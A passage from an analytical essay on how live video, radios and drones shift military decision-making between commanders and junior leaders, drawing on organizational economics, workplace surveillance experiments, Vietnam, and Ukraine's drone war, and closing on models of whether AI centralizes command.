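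StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016), a short article on a military news site, describes a battalion commander on the ground whose brigade, division and corps commanders might all be circling above him in helicopters, watching the battle and offering advice or giving orders. By the 1960s, even the White House could telephone a battalion in the bush. In earlier wars, according to StrategyPage, units had used the radio mostly to report progress, not to ask permission for every move. The article names no particular battle, so it is better evidence of what the equipment allowed than of how often senior commanders used it this way.

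In the waiting-line example, subordinates overload a leader by sending too many problems up to him. In Vietnam, superiors in helicopters also overloaded the battalion commander by sending down too many questions, which he had to answer while fighting. If three superiors each called him every fifteen minutes and each call took three minutes, he would spend 36 minutes of every hour on the radio with them. Hagenbeck's staff had a milder version of this problem during Operation Anaconda. Even when superiors only ask questions and leave the decision to their subordinate, answering them reduces the time he has to make it.

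Vietnam does not prove that better communications caused the overload. The Army usually replaced battalion commanders after about six months, which gave their superiors less time to learn whom they could trust. The war also had no steady front line to show who was winning, so headquarters relied on counts of such things as patrols and enemy dead. Either problem could have increased the demand for reports even with worse radios. But without helicopters and good radios, three levels of command could not have supervised the same firefight at once.

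### When overload gives juniors control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give a reason to worry less about leaders who refuse to delegate. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. A superior with too many decisions to study closely will approve many of her subordinates' proposals without much scrutiny, because she might do worse by choosing for herself. Her subordinates then have real authority over those decisions, even though she keeps formal authority.

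The experiment by Fehr and colleagues used a version of this theory. Let E be the chance that the superior finds out enough to choose for herself, and let e be the chance that the subordinate does. If she is informed, she picks the option she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his aims match hers. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

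E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

A subordinate's effort to gather information affects the outcome only when his superior is uninformed. If she is informed with probability E, the chance of this is 1 − E, so the better informed she is, the less reason he has to find anything out. In the simplest case, where the burden of effort rises with the square of the effort, his effort e is proportional to 1 − E. A superior who went from being informed 20 percent of the time to 60 percent would then halve her subordinate's effort.

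Suppose that the superior is informed with probability E, the subordinate is informed with probability e = 1 − E, and the subordinate's preferred choice is also the superior's with probability α = 0.8. If B is the superior's benefit from her preferred choice, she can expect 0.71B when she is informed 20 percent of the time and 0.73B when she is informed 60 percent of the time. The gain is small, and staying informed takes more of her time. If α is only 0.3, the same change raises her expected benefit from 0.39B to 0.65B, and watching closely is probably worth the time. Subordinates who understand and share the commander's intent have a higher α, so an army that explains its purposes well loses less when its commanders are too busy to watch.

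Overload can therefore be useful, because a superior's promise not to interfere is believable when everyone knows she has no time to. Aghion and Tirole even argue that, in a sense, the best organizations always operate with some overload. They add that urgent decisions also give subordinates more real authority, since the superior cannot investigate before it is too late. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) reaches a related result with a different theory, in which organizations whose members gain a lot from specializing tend to have fewer levels as speed becomes more important. If these theories are right, the backlog in the waiting-line example would rarely last. A leader who received 12.8 problems an hour could keep up by spending less than about four minutes and forty seconds on each, and at one minute each his subordinates would get an answer in little more than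 a minute on average.

An overloaded superior who approves proposals this quickly endorses many bad ones. Quick approval also depends on the superior knowing when she is not fully informed, which the theory assumes she does. Live video can make a commander confident without giving him enough information to judge correctly. Franks misread his map in 2003 but did not think he was uninformed, so he saw no reason to defer to the commanders on the spot.

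In an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, Aghion and Tirole's theory correctly predicted the direction of most changes in behavior between versions of the game. But players with authority searched for more information than was worthwhile, so real superiors may be slower to fall back on quick approval than the theory predicts.

Whether a unit may act before its commander replies matters most in a fast-moving situation. The US Army advises units to report what they intend to do and then act unless the commander refuses, so an overloaded commander delegates in practice. The rules for strikes on Taliban leaders in 2001 required crews to wait for approval, so when headquarters was busy or cautious, nobody fired and the crews gained no real authority over the strikes.

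Even a superior who approves everything can cause a delay. Before McChrystal changed the rule on approvals, his subordinates already had much of what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority" over strikes, but they still had to wait for him to say yes.

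## Whether being watched changes decisions when superiors stay silent

McChrystal watched his subordinates and mostly left the decisions to them. That restraint will not be enough if people decide differently simply because a superior can see them, as Perez argues they do. In *Cognitive Fratricide*, his March 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, he writes that it "does not matter" whether a battalion commander stays off the radio while a lieutenant clears a compound, because the lieutenant knows the feed is live.

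He explains why in *The Clarity Fallacy*, which the Modern War Institute published that May. Any decision can fail, and a leader whose superiors are watching also risks their disapproval. Headquarters used to judge decisions later, from reports, but a live feed lets it judge them as they happen. The leader then faces both risks at once, which gives him a reason to seek confirmation even though he already has the authority to act. In the essay's opening scene, a leader has a confirmed target and permission to act, but waits to see whether anyone will stop him and loses his chance.

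Perez has served for more than fourteen years and runs an Army recruiting station. He argues from experience and invented scenes, and offers no measurements. In the opening scene, headquarters also keeps sending the leader messages with questions while he hesitates, and these may delay him as much as knowing that people are watching.

Martin and Walck (2018) made a similar argument eight years earlier in *Hypervisibility*. They compare constant surveillance to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates cannot tell whether a guard is looking and so must behave as if he always is. A lieutenant cannot see who is watching the drone video either, so a commander who has turned away from the screen may still influence him. They acknowledge that they have no quantitative study. Their one example is a training exercise in which staff officers complained that they had less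 surveillance than they would in a real war. This suggests that the officers relied on the information surveillance gave them, not that they feared being watched.

Being watched could change a subordinate's behavior in three ways. He may ask for permission he does not need, which delays the decision. He may decide alone but choose the option that is easiest to defend, which causes no delay and is hard to distinguish from good judgment. Or he may hide what he is doing, which makes the superior's information less accurate.

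### Hiding the work

The best field evidence, from *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), shows workers hiding their methods from managers. Bernstein studied a mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see across floors as long as football fields. He first had three Chinese-born students work on the assembly lines for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Other workers taught the students faster methods that broke the posted rules, and told them to stop using them whenever a manager came near. One student judged the workers' way of labeling circuit boards at least four times as fast as the official way. Lookouts warned of approaching visitors, and output fell while managers watched. On one line, the man filling in the public production board wrote 240 units every hour without checking the real count.

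Bernstein then planned an experiment with more visibility, but changed his mind when a worker remarked that her line would be much more productive behind curtains. He chose two lines at random and had curtains hung around them for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains while 28 others worked in the open. Average output on the curtained lines rose 11 percent, from 216 to 240 defect-free devices an hour, while output on the other lines stayed at about 219. Bernstein's estimates of the gain range from about 15 to 25 devices an hour, depending on how he adjusted for differences between lines and days.

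Workers on the night shift thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, yet output rose more at night than by day. The improvement therefore probably did not come from people working harder because they knew they were in a study. The workers gave three reasons for it, which they thought mattered about equally: they could fix small problems as they arose, they could try new methods before having to explain them, and they wasted less time on interruptions and on hiding.

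The interruptions limit what the experiment can show about silent superiors. Before the curtains went up, passing engineers and managers chatted with workers, handled the devices and told people off. The curtains kept many of them away, so Bernstein could not separate the effect of being seen from the effect of being interrupted. The workers were also breaking rules, whereas Perez's squad leader is using authority he has. Someone who does the same task 2,400 times a shift can reliably tell whether a new method is better, but a lieutenant in an unfamiliar village cannot.

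A lieutenant can't easily hide from a drone, but he can avoid mentioning his doubts over the radio or write a report that matches what headquarters expected. Any dashboard can mislead in the same way. Managers who insisted on seeing a steady 240 on the production board got that number but learned nothing about how the line was running.

### Asking for permission

Workers at the factory also referred problems upward. When a fault slowed a line that managers could see, workers often stopped and waited for an expert, because managers who caught them improvising would blame them for the fault. In one case a bottleneck drew managers' attention at once, but two hours passed before the right engineer could authorize a repair. On the first day behind a curtain, a junior supervisor told workers to copy down the English error messages they could not read on their computers. He had the messages translated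 and posted beside the screens, and workers then cleared simple faults themselves. They still took serious problems to the engineers.

These workers needed approval under the factory's rules, so their waiting is weaker evidence for Perez than it first appears. Hospital residents, who are doctors in training, are a closer comparison because they already make many decisions about patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Closer supervision of resident physicians doesn't curb medical errors, study finds* reports on a randomized trial with 22 senior doctors and 188 residents in 2015–16. Each senior doctor sometimes joined the residents' rounds and sometimes was merely available. Joining the rounds did not significantly reduce medical errors, but interns, the most junior residents, spoke less, and residents felt they had less autonomy. However, the senior doctors were free to speak, and the reported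 results do not include how often residents asked for approval they did not need.

Unneeded requests could do a lot of harm when a commander is already busy, because everyone who needs an answer waits longer. But nobody has measured how many such requests a live feed causes.

### Choosing the defensible option

Professional tennis allows a precise measurement of how review changes decisions. From 2006, players could challenge an official's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would show everyone in the stadium where the ball had landed and overturn the call if it was wrong. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 matches played before this change with 589 played after it. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed in both periods, so the comparison includes wrong calls that nobody challenged.

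Under review, the rate of wrong "in" calls on balls that landed up to 20 millimeters outside the line was 8.6 percentage points higher, while the rate of wrong "out" calls on balls up to 20 millimeters inside it was 4.1 points lower. Officials seem to have leaned toward the mistake that would cause them less trouble under the rules. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is settled, but when it overturns an "out" call, play has already stopped, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may object.

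The officials did not become less accurate overall. Within 100 millimeters of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. But a change in the kind of error can matter even when the number of errors stays the same. Almog and colleagues calculate that the officials' response would reduce the value of review, rather than increase it, if an uncorrected "in" mistake did more than about four times as much harm as an uncorrected "out" mistake. A lieutenant may likewise expect more blame for a bad strike on video than for an opportunity he let pass. He would then hold fire more often, which could spare nearby civilians but also leave the enemy free to attack the next platoon.

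Before 2006, television commentators could already use Hawk-Eye to expose wrong calls, so public scrutiny was not entirely new when players gained the right to challenge calls that year. The challenges made it possible to reverse a call on the spot. The officials therefore resemble a lieutenant whose commander has both a live feed and a radio, even if the commander rarely uses the radio.

An experiment with remote workers comes closer to silent observation. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 Americans to sort images with the help of an AI system's recommendations. The workers knew that an evaluator's feedback would influence who was offered more work. According to the paper's 2025 version, 30 percent would be invited back at double pay. For some workers, the evaluator would see only how accurate they were. For others, the evaluator would also see how often they had changed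 an answer to match the AI's. The workers whose reliance was visible took less of the AI's advice and performed worse, without any evaluator interrupting them. They apparently gave up some accuracy to look more independent, although the evaluator was also judging their accuracy.

This is good evidence for Perez's second risk, since the workers were managing how their decisions would look. But they did not stop to ask anyone for permission, and they could not pass the decision to the evaluator. Someone who worries about appearances may choose differently instead of waiting, and a headquarters that looked only for delays would miss that change.

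### Control as a sign of distrust

Supervision might also weaken people's motivation. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a two-player game. The agent had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum or leave the choice open.

Agents gave less on average when the principal imposed a minimum of 5 or 10 points, even though a minimum should always help the principal if agents are selfish and give nothing unless forced. When the possible minimum was 5, agents gave about 25 points if left free and 12 if the principal imposed it. When it was 10, they gave about 23 if left free and about 17.5 if controlled. Imposing a minimum of 20 raised the average from about 17 to 25, because it forced agents who would have given little to give much more. Most of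 the agents who reacted badly to the minimum said they took it as a sign of distrust.

The principal in this game restricts the agent's choice but does not watch him make it, so the result applies more directly to a rule that lieutenants must ask before entering a building than to a commander silently watching a live feed. Being watched would have a similar effect only if the lieutenant took it to mean that his commander doubted him. He has little reason to think so if every platoon has a drone overhead, but good reason if the commander starts watching only his. In a later version of the game, the negative effect of control disappeared when the minimum applied to both players.

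Recent experiments with AI supervision also suggest that reactions depend on who the workers are. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food charity. Those who cared little about the cause put in 11 to 14 percent less effort when an AI system evaluated them instead of a person, while strongly committed volunteers worked equally hard under either. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found that people with an AI evaluator produced more, but of lower quality for a given amount of output. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), an AI manager watched people in real time as they completed a video game task. It paid them 40 percent less than human managers did, without demotivating them. All three experiments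 compare AI with human evaluators, so they can't show what would happen if nobody were watching.

### When observation improves conduct

Baseball offers a more encouraging example. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, with a camera system making the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.1 million calls made since 2015. In 2026 the strike zone that umpires applied moved closer to the official one than the earlier trend would predict, and famous players' advantage over others appears to have shrunk. After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their next decisions near that edge of the zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. The league also changed its definition of the zone in 2026, which may account for part of the shift even though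 the study measured every season against a common standard.

Bernstein himself cites research on supermarket cashiers, who worked faster within sight of more productive colleagues. Cashiers and umpires both do practiced tasks with a clear standard. Bernstein also cites a long-standing psychological finding that people in the presence of others favor their best-practiced responses over riskier experiments. If that holds in combat, a watched platoon would do its drills well but be slower to try something new when a drill did not fit. Martin and Walck fear this outcome because mission command expects soldiers to depart from orders that no longer suit the situation.

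A recording can also protect a subordinate by showing that the men he fired on were armed. Whether he expects that protection depends on how his superiors have used recordings before. Martin and Walck cite a study of police in Phoenix, where officers resisted body cameras partly because they feared the footage would be used against them.

### Limiting what superiors see and ask

Perez wants commanders to set periods, in training and on operations, when units work without continuous observation, and then to assess how speed and initiative change. Bernstein's experiment comes closest to testing this. It supports limiting what superiors see more than cutting them off, because managers still had a computer count of each line's output and could walk through the curtain whenever they liked. A battalion could keep the map of its platoons' positions and turn off the video. Workers behind the curtains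 also saw more of one another's work than before, and they had a monitor installed that showed their true output. An army could copy this by sharing a platoon's video with neighboring platoons but not with headquarters.

Bernstein did not test alternating periods with and without observation. He had hoped to remove the curtains and see whether output fell, but the factory's busy season and then a change of products prevented it. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, a study of three Taiwanese hospitals, provides some evidence on how long periods without observation could safely last. It reports that patients did no worse when a resident worked independently for 30 to 120 minutes than for less than 30, but were more likely to return within three days when the resident did so for more than 120. The hospitals did not assign these times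 at random, and residents had less autonomy with the most urgent cases, so the two-hour limit may reflect differences between patients, and the limit in a firefight would be different in any case.

Without the feed, a commander cannot warn the platoon about men behind the next wall, though a drone operator who answers to the lieutenant could do so instead. Turning off the feed also achieves little if headquarters replays the video the next day to find fault, since the lieutenant will still be thinking about how his decision will look.

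Perez also asks staff officers to hold back requests for updates once an operation has begun. Nobody has tested this in an experiment, but two cases make it plausible. In Bernstein's study, workers behind curtains found managers' visits less frequent and more useful, and Hagenbeck's regular reports during Operation Anaconda reduced questions from distant staffs. Fewer questions would give the lieutenant more time but would not make him any less visible.

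Commanders could address unneeded requests more directly by naming in advance the decisions that a junior leader must make without confirmation. Perez points out that a leader may know he is allowed to decide without knowing that he is expected to. If the commander has told the lieutenant to choose his own doors, asking for approval, rather than choosing without it, would look bad on the feed. This remedy would take little effort, but it is untested and could backfire if junior leaders assume that they need approval for anything not on the list. Commanders could avoid that problem by instead listing the few decisions that junior leaders must refer upward and leaving the rest to them.

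Either list will work only if superiors respect it after something goes wrong. Police1's *Supervision, culture and trust in an always-on video environment* recommends that police departments separate routine coaching from disciplinary investigations when reviewing video, so that officers do not see every review as a trap. The article is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own, in a series sponsored by Motorola Solutions, which sells police cameras. The advice is still sensible, because a list will not reassure a lieutenant who has seen a colleague punished for a reasonable decision.

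Martin and Walck proposed an exercise in which headquarters would observe some units and not others. Adding a group whose commander watches but stays silent would separate the effect of being seen from the effect of being interrupted. Researchers could then count requests for approval, time the decisions and compare the options leaders chose. Comparing the options matters because the feed could make a unit too cautious without slowing its decisions.

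## Live drone video and command in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest current test of how live video affects command, although neither army has kept some units unwatched for comparison. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both sides have kept large numbers of camera drones over the front. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Watling (2025) calls this constant observation the most transformative element of the war. Bondar (2025) writes in *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* that by 2025 the Ukrainian military was processing tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day.

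### Inside a command post

Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix*, published in May 2025, describes a night in a command post of the 412th Nemesis Regiment. The regiment flies heavy bomber drones, and its pilots can sit hundreds of kilometers from its ground crews. The post covered several dozen kilometers of the Zaporizhzhia front. A scout watching a reconnaissance drone's video spotted a Russian tank, and the chief of staff ordered an attack at once. Another drone group wanted the same tank, so a planner told it over a shared channel that Nemesis had claimed it. A ground crew took seven or eight minutes to rearm a drone, and a pilot then flew it toward the tank from about 20 kilometers away. Before the drone arrived, a small attack drone from another unit hit the tank, which drove off too fast for Nemesis to catch.

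Vito was not an officer and had no military training before the army called him up in spring 2024. His regiment works with the brigades along the front but is not under their command. Nobody in the scene asks a higher headquarters for permission to strike.

Headquarters watch infantry more closely. Watling reports that by August 2025, a Ukrainian company command post normally had a drone above its soldiers as they moved, and the staff used it to coordinate them with jamming, air defense and artillery. The Russian army directs its infantry from a higher level of command. Axe (2025) explains in *Russian Infantry Are Now Carrying Their Own Drones Into Combat* that a battalion or brigade usually controls the small Russian surveillance drones. Its headquarters watches the video and radios information to infantry groups of a few soldiers.

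Ukrainian units use Delta, a cloud-based system that the defense ministry officially adopted in 2023, to share much of what they see. One part of it, Vezha, streams drone video, another plots intelligence on a digital map, and a third, Mission Control, keeps drone crews from accidentally jamming one another. Volunteers built two other programs, Kropyva and GIS Arta, which connect drones and forward observers to artillery. Bondar writes that unit commanders and even individual soldiers can open the processed intelligence on phones and tablets, so it helps them as well as headquarters.

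### Infantry attacks directed from headquarters

On 4 June 2023, at the start of Ukraine's summer offensive, a mechanized brigade attacked the village of Novodarivka. *Stormbreak* (Watling and Reynolds 2023) reconstructs the attack from participants' accounts, captured documents and unpublished video. One company was driving through a six-meter-wide lane that engineers had blasted across a minefield when its command post, watching by drone, saw two Russian tanks come out and called in artillery. The company's frightened drivers sped up and strayed from the lane, and the company lost every vehicle to mines. The video helped the command post direct artillery, but it could not keep the drivers in the lane.

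A platoon to the west then noticed that the Russians had shifted position and could no longer see into a fold in the ground. The platoon crept along the fold into the village and helped take the crossroads. Thick foliage hid the fold from drones overhead, so someone watching their video could hardly have found this route.

Watling and Reynolds found that junior leaders with experience of attacking were scarce in 2023. Units therefore passed control of fights up to headquarters with more experienced officers. This overloaded the brigade headquarters and limited the size and complexity of the operations they could manage.

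Only 3 percent of Ukrainian artillery missions fired smoke, although smoke helped to confuse the Russian defenders near the village of Rivnopil that June. Smoke also blocks the view from drones, and commanders consistently preferred to keep that view. Watling and Reynolds consider this understandable, because commanders need to see where their troops are to support them quickly with artillery. They also take it as a sign that brigades did not trust junior leaders to act without being watched. However, the 3 percent figure overstates the commanders' preference, because Ukrainian artillery was also short of smoke rounds, according to RUSI's later report on the offensive.

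*Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024) reports that twelve brigades were supposed to break through 30 kilometers of front in seven days, but the largest attacks involved one battalion. Brigade headquarters managed separate attacks by single companies, two levels down, instead of fitting them into a plan for the whole brigade. This finding rests on interviews with brigade staff in July 2023. Watling and colleagues worked with the Ukrainian General Staff, and they write that their analysis is not impartial and avoids assigning blame. They attribute the offensive's failure to late equipment, short training and poor planning, and do not suggest that live video caused it.

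Russian practice in 2025 is the clearest case of headquarters making small decisions. Watling describes soldiers setting out toward Ukrainian lines in groups of two to five, each with a radio around his neck. A command post follows them by drone and guides them to their hiding place, whereas an American squad leader would expect to choose the route himself.

Ukrainian officers' complaints about micromanagement mostly concern General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who became commander-in-chief in February 2024. Anonymous officers told Ukrainska Pravda that his headquarters set the coordinates of infantry positions for platoons and even squads, according to Eastern Brief's *One Army, Two Generals*. One said that a soldier who dug a trench elsewhere could face criminal charges, and that placing trenches was "the job of a platoon leader, not the General Staff". The Kyiv Independent reported that Oleksandr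 Shyrshyn, a commander who announced his resignation on Facebook in 2025, told the General Staff he hoped their children "will serve in the infantry and carry out your orders". In May 2026, MilitaryLand's *Skilled Officers Leaving Ukrainian Army Amid Totalitarian Command Style* reported that a growing number of experienced commanders were leaving and citing excessive micromanagement.

Officers who resign in anger are not neutral witnesses, and none of these reports includes a count of such orders. Still, so many complaints over two years are hard to dismiss. They are weaker evidence about the effect of live video, because a general can decide where a trench should go with only a map, and Soviet generals did so without drones.

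### Strikes that need no general's approval

Russia's 2022 invasion moved too fast for Ukraine to direct its defense centrally. The front was more than 1,000 kilometers long, and Bondar writes that Ukraine's leaders gave small units and junior officers extensive authority to make their own decisions. Local militias joined the new Territorial Defense Forces and fought largely on their own. Her paper, which Microsoft helped fund, relies mostly on other people's studies for this account, but the speed of the invasion and the length of the front make it believable.

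Drones later gave junior leaders many more decisions to make. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, an undated article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, says that a Ukrainian squad leader can now observe several square miles and may direct strikes 10 to 15 kilometers deep. It argues that officers used to hold authority partly because they knew more than their soldiers, and that drones have eroded this advantage. Small units often have a more detailed and current picture than headquarters, so sending everything upward would only slow them down. The article concedes that formal authorization remains with the chain of command. It relies partly on first-hand observation and does not report how often squads strike without asking permission.

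The Nemesis regiment's experience shows both the advantage and the drawback of this freedom. Vito could decide in seconds because he did not have to ask anyone. Units from different organizations also used a shared channel to agree on who would attack, much as advocates of network-centric warfare had hoped. But at least three of them went after the same tank. Vito said tanks had become so rare there that everyone wanted to chase them.

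Watling found some formal delegation too. In the more successful Ukrainian units he studied in 2025, coordination had moved from brigade headquarters down to battalions. An attack now combines so many kinds of drones, jammers, guns and vehicles that a single company may need a battalion's worth of support. The battalion commander is usually the closest commander to the attack with enough staff to coordinate all this. The brigades' close involvement in 2023 therefore seems less like meddling, since a company commander could hardly have coordinated so much alone.

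The same technology has therefore had different effects on different decisions. A squad in a trench may have little say over where it moves, while a drone crew chooses what to destroy. The difference may come from who has the relevant knowledge. Nobody on the ground can see a truck ten kilometers behind Russian lines, so whoever is watching the drone's video knows the most about it, even from an office hundreds of kilometers away. But much of what matters in a soldier's own trench never appears on camera.

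### Other reasons why decisions move

Ukraine's army grew much faster than its supply of trained officers. Watling and Reynolds wrote in 2023 that brigades often had skilled commanders but few people who could plan an operation. Most experienced brigade staffs were already holding the front. The new brigades sent into the offensive consisted largely of recruits who had trained for five weeks in Britain and perhaps another month as units. In a typical battalion, only about two platoons were fully capable of leading an assault. Commanders would have had good reason to control such troops closely even without drones.

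Soviet habits are another cause. Ukraine inherited a rigid command system much like Russia's, and began adopting NATO standards only after the war in Donbas started in 2014. In NV's *Intelligence officer highlights major command issues in Ukraine's military strategy*, an undated interview, an officer called Pilgrim says that Ukrainian commanders used to act more independently but have recently gone back to Soviet-style tactics. He also sees serious problems among platoon and company commanders. The timing doesn't show what caused the change, because during 2024 Ukraine greatly expanded its drone fleet, changed its commander-in-chief and ran short of experienced infantry.

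These habits can also keep commanders from making decisions. Another Kyiv Independent report, on the army's troubles in 2024, describes how a commander called Veter lost men after a neighboring National Guard commander concealed a problem on the battlefield. Higher commanders then avoided taking responsibility for sending reinforcements or ordering a retreat. Veter complained that his superiors decided too little, and more video would not have made them more willing to decide.

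The danger of moving near the front gives commanders another reason to rely on screens. *Lessons That Transfer* (2026), from the Hague research center HCSS, describes a kill zone ten to thirty kilometers deep. Soldiers survive in it by spreading out, and by 2025 a typical Ukrainian fighting position held two or three people. A lieutenant who could once have walked along his platoon's trench may now see most of his soldiers only by drone. In that case the video restores some of the view he lost when his soldiers spread out, and his superiors' access to it is incidental.

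Jamming, by contrast, makes it harder for headquarters to control a fight remotely. An undated account on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes an operations center that sees a fight through dozens of drone feeds but "cannot micromanage through jamming, lag, and chaos". One soldier on the ground therefore commands the mission and can call in attack drones or artillery himself. The units Watling studied try to attack when cameras work worst, in bad weather and during the hours when thermal cameras show little contrast. They also jam heavily, which interferes with their own drones as well as Russian ones. Troops who can move only when headquarters guides them would be poorly suited to such an attack.

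Russian infantry face a similar limit. Axe reports that in late 2025 the luckiest groups were getting more than nine miles past the front, beyond the range of the drones guiding them. That December, a Ukrainian drone operator said he had seen Russians send drone operators with an assault group. It was the first time he had seen this in four years. If the practice spreads, small groups will have their own drone video and rely less on a headquarters to tell them where to go. But this was one sighting, and the operators may still take orders by radio.

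### Guiding raw troops and planning the battle

Inexperience is a good reason for central direction. A recruit with two months of training may not know how to cross a field under fire, while an officer at a screen may have done it many times and can see the machine gun beyond the next tree line. Garicano's theory also supports referring such problems upward, since Ukraine in 2023 had no time to train its recruits further, and drones and radios made it easy to ask for help. Letting recruits decide for themselves in the name of mission command would probably have killed more of them.

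Ukraine could not quickly add trained staff officers as more questions reached its headquarters. A brigade headquarters that spends the morning steering one company through a minefield has fewer people to work out what the brigade's other companies should do next, or how to follow up if the attack succeeds. The General Staff had a plan for the whole offensive, but nobody at brigade level turned it into a connected series of attacks. Live video probably made this worse without being the main cause. Watling and colleagues think few Ukrainian staff officers could have coordinated a larger attack, so some brigades might have had no better plan without it.

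Watling and Reynolds recommended training junior leaders and staff officers at the same time. A brigade can stop directing platoons only when the platoons can manage on their own, and it benefits from stopping only if someone at headquarters knows how to plan. A better-staffed brigade could also have one team guide an inexperienced company while another prepared for the next battle.

The units in Watling's 2025 study do plan further ahead. They spend five to ten days on each sector, first finding and destroying the drones, guns and supply routes that support the defenders, then sending in infantry. Two of their commanders estimated losses of 5 to 10 percent in successful attacks with this method, against up to 50 percent in failed attacks with other methods. Comparing losses in successful and failed attacks exaggerates the method's benefit, but the method clearly requires someone to plan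 beyond the immediate objective.

Drone crews can also neglect the larger battle. *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*, by Gusev, reports a complaint by Ryan O'Leary, who once commanded a company of foreign volunteers. He says Ukrainian pilots concentrate on killing infantrymen, which looks impressive on video and produces good statistics, while Russian supply lines farther back go unhit. Robert Brovdi, who took command of Ukraine's drone forces in June 2025, answers that the problem is a lack of resources. Watling's interviews that August partly support Brovdi, since officers in drone regiments told him they used small attack drones inefficiently because they lacked other weapons. But even with enough weapons, crews who each choose the best target they can see will not necessarily cut off a Russian supply route.

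Russia has many more soldiers to lose than Ukraine and less interest in keeping them alive. Watling judged in 2025 that Russian attacks were becoming more effective but remained inefficient, because Russia trains its infantry badly and loses them before they gain experience. Drone guidance may help perpetuate this lack of training and experience, because a headquarters that can steer an untrained soldier to a tree line has less reason to train him, and a soldier who has only followed directions learns little he could teach the next recruit.

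### What a screen cannot show about a unit

Roger McDermott, a specialist in the Russian military, argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that even a headquarters with enough staff and a perfect video link would lack important facts about its own troops. Two companies could look identical on a commander's screen when only one was fit to attack. A blue icon on a map can show where a company is, but not necessarily whether its leader has slept in the past two days, whether two platoons have lost their best sergeants, or whether the soldiers trust newly arrived replacements.

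McDermott takes his main evidence from Aleksandr Svechin, a Russian officer who left the army's general headquarters to command a regiment in August 1915. That month, a higher headquarters ordered Svechin to hold his regiment forward and protect a neighboring corps. The order reached him hours after he had begun to withdraw, and his division then reprimanded him for disobeying it. When Svechin confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of his actions. The division had issued the reprimand largely to protect itself in its dealings with the other formation. Live video would have shown the division that the regiment was already moving, but the division would still have wanted a reprimand on file.

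The article contains no interviews or data from Ukraine, and McDermott edited and translated the memoir he relies on. A commander today can also ask a company by radio how much its soldiers have slept. He may not get an honest answer in an army where officers hide bad news, and he may not think to ask if the video seems to show him enough.

Junior leaders who can see the video are still less able than senior commanders to use it. Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* points out that a company commander may see nearly the same map and video as the brigade commander, who has a staff of 150 to help make sense of them. A company commander in contact with the enemy has only a few people to help.

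McDermott stops short of concluding that commanders should always delegate. He writes that "decentralization without competence produces disorder", which fits RUSI's account of 2023. Late in August 1915, Svechin left a difficult night withdrawal largely to his battalion commanders, and they brought the regiment out in good order. He knew his troops well because he spent a lot of time with his companies, talking to the soldiers. The kill zone in Ukraine makes such visits far more dangerous, so commanders there depend more on screens to learn what Svechin learned in person, although screens show those things worst.

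## Whether AI moves command decisions up or down

AI could do some of a brigade staff's work for a company commander, which would help him make decisions on his own. It could also let the brigade follow every company at once, which would make it easier for the brigade commander to make those decisions instead. Economists and officers have argued for both outcomes, mostly without evidence from combat.

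### When local knowledge can travel

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge needed is held by people on the spot who cannot pass it on in time. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what surplus stock he could draw on if deliveries stopped. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It turns local, unspoken knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy, and it lets headquarters process more of that data. AI can learn an expert's habits from transcripts of her work, or find patterns in sales that no shopkeeper had noticed.

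The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Everyone first decides how much effort to invest, such as time spent learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds according to what each person adds. A manager who owns her café gets a larger share because she could still earn something from it if she fell out with headquarters.

Suppose first that the managers cannot transfer their knowledge. A headquarters that owns both cafés still can't run either well without the manager who knows the customers. Owning them gives headquarters no extra reason to invest. The managers, meanwhile, lose what they could have earned alone and so have less reason to learn, which makes local control better.

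Once headquarters can hold the knowledge, the answer depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other number, α, is the share of that effort's value that the manager could realize alone, without headquarters. Her reward for extra effort depends on what it would add if all three worked together (with a weight of 1/3), if she worked only with headquarters (1/6), and if she worked alone (1/2). The first part is the same whoever owns the cafés. Central control multiplies the second by λ but removes the third, because a manager who owns nothing earns nothing alone. It gives her the stronger incentive if:

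λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns both cafés, so central control is better overall whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, this threshold is 1.6, so central control is better if coordination makes a manager's effort more than 60 percent more valuable. If α is 0.8, the threshold is 3.4. Central control can also be better below these thresholds if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'.

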